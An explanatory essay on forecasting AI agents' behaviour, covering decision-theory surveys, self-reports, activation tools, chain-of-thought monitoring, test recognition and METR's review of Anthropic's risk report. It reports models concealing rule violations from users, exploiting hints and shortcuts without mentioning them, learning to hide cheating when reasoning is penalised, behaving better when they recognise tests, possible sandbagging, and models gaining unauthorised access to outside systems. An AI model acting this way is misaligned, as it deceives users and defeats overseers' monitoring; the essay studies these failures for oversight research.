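Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024. Some questions, such as what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends in a given case, have an answer that every decision theorist would accept. Others ask what the agent should do, which decision theorists dispute. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour EDT more on the disputed ones, and a model's views were fairly consistent across different types of question. A stated view must be consistent to predict anything, but this consistency shows only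 that a model's answers to some questions predict its answers to others.

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, every model tested endorsed one-boxing, a position only a minority of philosophers hold. Because the models all agreed, their answers are little help in identifying which of them, if any, would actually take both boxes.

The agreement might reflect either what the models would do or what they have read. Much of the online writing about Newcomb's problem comes from communities that favour one-boxing, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that a model's account of itself often comes from general text about AI. Asking a model which box it would take doesn't show which explanation is right, because there is no real money and no predictor has acted. The model may treat the question as a request for the best argument.

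In Kundu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, GPT 5.4 mini defected even against an opponent described as 100% similar to it, where EDT recommends cooperating. This gives some reason to doubt that a model's endorsement of one-boxing would predict how it plays. Similarly, two-hour interviews with people helped to predict their survey answers but not their choices in economic games.

Training can also change a model's decision theory. In 2026, researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas between copies of itself, and the training moved it towards CDT. This may seem surprising, because copies would appear to have the best reasons to cooperate. The arithmetic of ordinary reinforcement learning suggests why it might happen. Suppose that each copy cooperates with probability g, that their random draws are independent, and that training rewards each copy for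 its own payoff. With the payoffs used for FairBot and DupocBot, a copy that cooperates gets on average

2g − (1 − g) = 3g − 1,

while a copy that defects gets 3g. Defecting earns exactly 1 more whatever g is, so training that reinforces the better-paid action will make the copies defect more often. Two copies that always cooperate get 2 each, and two that always defect get 0, but the training compares actions within a given population and never compares the populations. This is how CDT evaluates the choice too, since it holds the other player's action fixed. A training method that rewarded the copies for their joint payoff, or made them use the same random draw, would remove this pressure.

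A seller who relied on a survey of Kimi's views taken before such training could therefore be badly wrong about how it plays afterwards. The same kind of training could also be used to test whether a model's stated views predict its choices, which the surveys don't do. Researchers could train some copies of a model towards CDT and others towards EDT, ask each copy for its view, and then have it negotiate with similar agents for real rewards, without mentioning Newcomb or the Prisoner's Dilemma. The stated views would be informative if they varied with the copies' choices, but not if every copy still endorsed one-boxing while half of them defected.

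### Models with a reason to mislead

A model that wrongly denies it would do something harmful may be unable to predict its own behaviour, or may be concealing what it predicts. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways of making an honest answer easier. In one, borrowed from surveys of people, the model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in, not which ones. Comparing the totals for lists with and without the harmful behaviour shows how often the model counts that behaviour, without requiring an open admission. On the four tests where they tried this, the resulting rates had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.10).

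Rewording the question in slang, and adding that models do this sort of thing all the time, stopped one model's denials on one test and raised its correlation to about 0.47. The same wording didn't work on the others, and more explicit questions made the results worse. In the test of misusing tools under pressure, five of six models still predicted a rate of exactly zero in every condition, even after reading a full description of how the test worked.

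These results suggest that most of the models had little self-knowledge to hide. But Blandfort and Pawar also varied the models' incentives and acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. They also couldn't check whether the models recognised the tests. If a model behaved well because it knew it was being tested, both its self-report and its measured behaviour would be misleading, and every method would score well for predicting how the model behaves in tests rather than how it behaves elsewhere.

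When nobody can measure an agent's behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general or measuring a similar model. A seller who relied on measurements of other models would not have to trust anything Tolliver said. But this protects the seller only if Tolliver behaves like those models. If Tolliver's vendor had trained it to cheat on one kind of contract, the seller would make the same forecast as for an honest agent.

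Reading the network's activations could in principle expose such a difference. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate a model's activations into words or lists of concepts, and asked it which edits would change Gemma 3's behaviour. From the transcript alone, Opus gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 81% of the time. None of the tools raised this figure. Their output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the output of the tool they examined most closely described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

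The same kinds of tool had worked earlier on models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide something, such as a secret word. Such narrow training tends to leave concepts in the activations that don't appear in the prompt, and an investigator can look for them. A vendor who gave Tolliver a hidden rule through brief extra training might therefore leave a detectable trace. If Tolliver had instead learned to cheat gradually during its ordinary training, there might be nothing unusual for the tools to find.

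## Observations of the written reasoning of AI systems

Most leading language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it is the closest anyone can come in practice to watching an agent deliberate. Suppose Tolliver runs on such a model and writes two pages of reasoning before each message to a seller. A monitor, usually another language model, can read those pages before the message goes out and stop Tolliver if they contain a plan to cheat. The monitor predicts one particular choice without using Tolliver's account of its own tendencies or measurements of similar models.

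Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described monitoring a model's written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They gave two reasons to expect this reasoning to reveal what the model intends. The model may need to write out its reasoning to complete hard tasks, and it may tend to do so on easier tasks even when it doesn't need to. Changes in how developers build and train models could remove either reason.

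Sellers often can't read the reasoning. *Beyond Training* notes that OpenAI's reasoning models show customers only a summary, and that Google's programming interface returns only a cryptographic signature instead of the reasoning. Anthropic has a setting that returns the full text. The developer is therefore usually best placed to use this kind of prediction, and the seller may have to trust the developer's report of the result.

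### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A language model writes one token at a time and does a fixed number of sequential computational steps for each. If a problem takes more sequential steps than that, at least some of the intermediate results have to pass through the text. Suppose Tolliver, a language model, has to schedule deliveries from forty suppliers with conflicting dates. If it can't find a schedule without writing out its working, a different schedule would have required different working, so the text is accurate under deviation.

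Suppose that Tolliver, an AI system, only has to decide whether to keep a promise. It may decide before it writes anything, and it could then write the same paragraphs whichever way it had decided. Newcomb's problem is similar, because comparing the payoffs takes only a line of arithmetic. Two pages of reasoning in favour of one-boxing are therefore weaker evidence of what a model will do than two pages of working out a schedule.

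Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) drew an optimistic conclusion from this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*: serious harm usually takes complicated planning, and a model that has to plan in writing will find it hard to hide the plan. But a hard task can include a decision that is easy enough to make without writing. Tolliver may need two pages to work out the schedule, yet decide to pay one supplier late without writing any reasoning about it. The title of a later paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), states this limit.

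*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as dependent on five conditions, all of which must hold, and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. The first is that the model reasons in text and needs to do so for complex tasks. Models that reason in "latent" form, passing internal numerical states from step to step without turning them into words, would fail this condition.

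*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines how much harder monitoring becomes when models reason in latent states instead of written text. A model answers the same question with and without a hint, and a monitor tries to detect whether it relied on the hint. In mathematics, a monitor that reads ordinary written reasoning can do as well as a probe of the model's internal states, because it can see that the working doesn't lead to the hinted answer. Latent models leave no written working to check. Training monitors on a translation of the latent states into words made up for this loss in mathematics but not in general question answering.

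### Reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer

The hint experiment has been the standard test since Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions containing one of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

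The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A monitor that relied on these mentions would have missed almost all of the exploitation in those five settings.

These models are old by late 2026, and the test is hard for monitors because a model can use a hint without working through any steps. Later measurements support that explanation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites MonitorBench, a benchmark whose prompts contain different kinds of planted influence. Monitors did better when the influence was an extra condition the model had to take into account while working out its answer than when it was a cue that mainly affected the final answer.

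A flaw that a researcher plants may not resemble what models do when left alone. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* therefore tests monitors on physics questions hard enough that leading models get them wrong without a planted flaw. Similarly, a monitor that always catches cheating when Tolliver has been told to cheat might still miss cheating that Tolliver comes to by itself.

The text could also mean something other than it appears to. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing), reports that Anthropic checked for a hidden code by training on paraphrased reasoning. Performance didn't fall, so the exact wording didn't seem to matter. Mowshowitz objects that the test used competition mathematics, where a model has nothing to hide. The result does rule out a code that the model needs for its ordinary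 work, which is the kind most likely to develop by accident.

### What reading the reasoning has caught

Despite these gaps, monitoring models' reasoning has caught much misbehaviour that monitoring their actions alone missed. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, and one that also saw its reasoning caught 95%.

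*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent built from an official tutorial that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the model identified the rule it had to follow and a way to comply, then broke the rule and considered how to hide this from the user. Its answer to the user concealed the violation, so somebody who read only the answer would have had no reason to look further.

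The evaluation group METR tested the same idea with a person in the model's place. Its June progress report (METR, 2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents, and succeeded with only modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors can read their notes.

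That conclusion depends on models being bad at keeping things out of their written reasoning. According to the title of a 2026 paper, reasoning models do struggle to control their chains of thought, but there are exceptions. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this control. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

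Mowshowitz's commentary *Gemini 4 Argon* summarizes Google's results for its next large model, Argon. According to that summary, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and the model can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, but then does worse on hard tasks. This loss of performance matters because written reasoning, like the signs of emotion in Frank's theory, is trustworthy as long as the model needs it for its work and performs worse when it distorts it. On easy tasks, distorting the reasoning may barely affect performance.

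### Why penalising the reasoning weakens it as evidence

If a developer finds plans to cheat in a model's reasoning and trains the model not to write them, the model can learn to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose that an honest attempt at a task earns an average reward of 0.6 and a shortcut earns 1, and that the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 0.5, which is less than honest work, but one that it doesn't mention still earns 1. Training reinforces whatever scores best, so it favours shortcuts that the model doesn't mention.

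When Baker and colleagues deliberately penalised a model's bad thoughts, it went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google later did something similar by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

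Cheng quotes the figures from Google's full safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly level, so the penalty probably caused the decline in such mentions.

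To see how this affects a monitor, suppose the model took shortcuts on 100 of every 1,000 tasks at first, this number rose by the same 26%, and honest solutions never mention shortcuts.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Share of clean-looking reasoning that hides a shortcut | 1.2% | 5.0% |

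The monitor would report a tenth fewer shortcuts even though the model took a quarter more. Reasoning that looked clean would be four times as likely as before to hide a shortcut. Mentioned shortcuts fall much less in this table than the 61% fall in vocabulary, which suggests that the model often still referred to a shortcut but used fewer or different words. If so, a monitor that searches for particular terms would lose more of its ability to detect shortcuts than one that reads for meaning.

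The penalty therefore brought the model closer to undetectable deviations, as in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem. The model was still far from that point at the end of Google's run, when it mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. This was a single small run, and a longer one might have brought the model closer.

Google counts monitoring of reasoning among its most effective techniques, and says that it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Keeping training from influencing the reasoning is hard. According to a section heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". The pressure can also be indirect, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. Training a model to give answers that look good may therefore make its reasoning look good as well, even if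 no grader reads it.

### Models that recognise tests

A predictor who reads Tolliver's reasoning in a test still has to assume that Tolliver will reason the same way when the money is real. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models for the probability that each was a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a test a higher probability than a real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. That model dates from early 2025, and it has since become more common for models to recognise tests.

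Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that recognising a test changes what a model does. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this belief and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model noticing the test, though the researchers couldn't say how much.

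Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better in cases it classifies as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. If it classifies 80% of tests and 5% of real cases as tests, it would misbehave in 2.8% of tests and about 9.6% of real cases.

Developers' system cards measure in several ways whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The simplest is to count how often its reasoning mentions a test. This count misses silent recognition, and it would fall if training had discouraged such remarks, even if the model still recognised tests just as often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) also describes a check that doesn't depend on what the model writes. The model had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, so researchers found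 the patterns in its activations that represent "this is a test" and suppressed them. Misbehaviour then increased in some of the tests. The check assumes that the researchers found the right patterns.

Anthropic also checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz reports that a model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for signs of this. Anthropic argues that a model would be unlikely to underperform on purpose without ever writing about it. Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true of more capable models. The results with hints suggest that the assumption may not be safe even now, because models often failed to mention the hints that had influenced their answers.

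Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance. In Mowshowitz's summary, Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and the evidence on whether this changes its behaviour is mixed. An example from its reasoning shows why the question is hard to settle. Argon decided against tampering with a program because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Its good behaviour alone would not have revealed this motive, and the motive gives no assurance that Argon would behave well when it did not expect to appear in a paper.

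Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Predicting how a model behaves when it believes nothing is at stake can therefore matter outside the laboratory too.

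Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a fourth because some transcripts weren't in the set. It then scanned about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. Records on that scale help show what models have done, but they can't establish what a model would do in a situation it has never believed was real.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

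Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines these kinds of evidence in one argument. It claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain contexts. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, as the Japanese trade outlet ITmedia noted. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6.

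Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the new report for METR in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A forecast based on what an agent can't do needs no model of how it decides, because it makes little difference whether the agent would choose a catastrophic plan it couldn't carry out. Unlike most methods that depend on reading an agent's intentions, this forecast still works if the agent pretends or changes its mind, but it stops working once the agent is capable enough to carry out such a plan.

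Jurkovic and colleagues called the evidence in Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their concern is accuracy under deviation. Anthropic's conclusion may well be correct for its current models, but it is weak evidence if the same tests would have produced the same conclusion about a misaligned model that recognised the tests. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggests.

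The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the argument as Anthropic presented it and couldn't test the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change before publication.

Their doubt could be tested directly by having another team secretly make some of a set of models misaligned, then running the whole assessment on the set to see whether the verdicts differed between the altered and unaltered models. Anthropic's report already draws on experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, so part of this work has been done. Making the altered models realistic is harder, because a model that had gradually learned to misbehave might also have learned what its graders could see.
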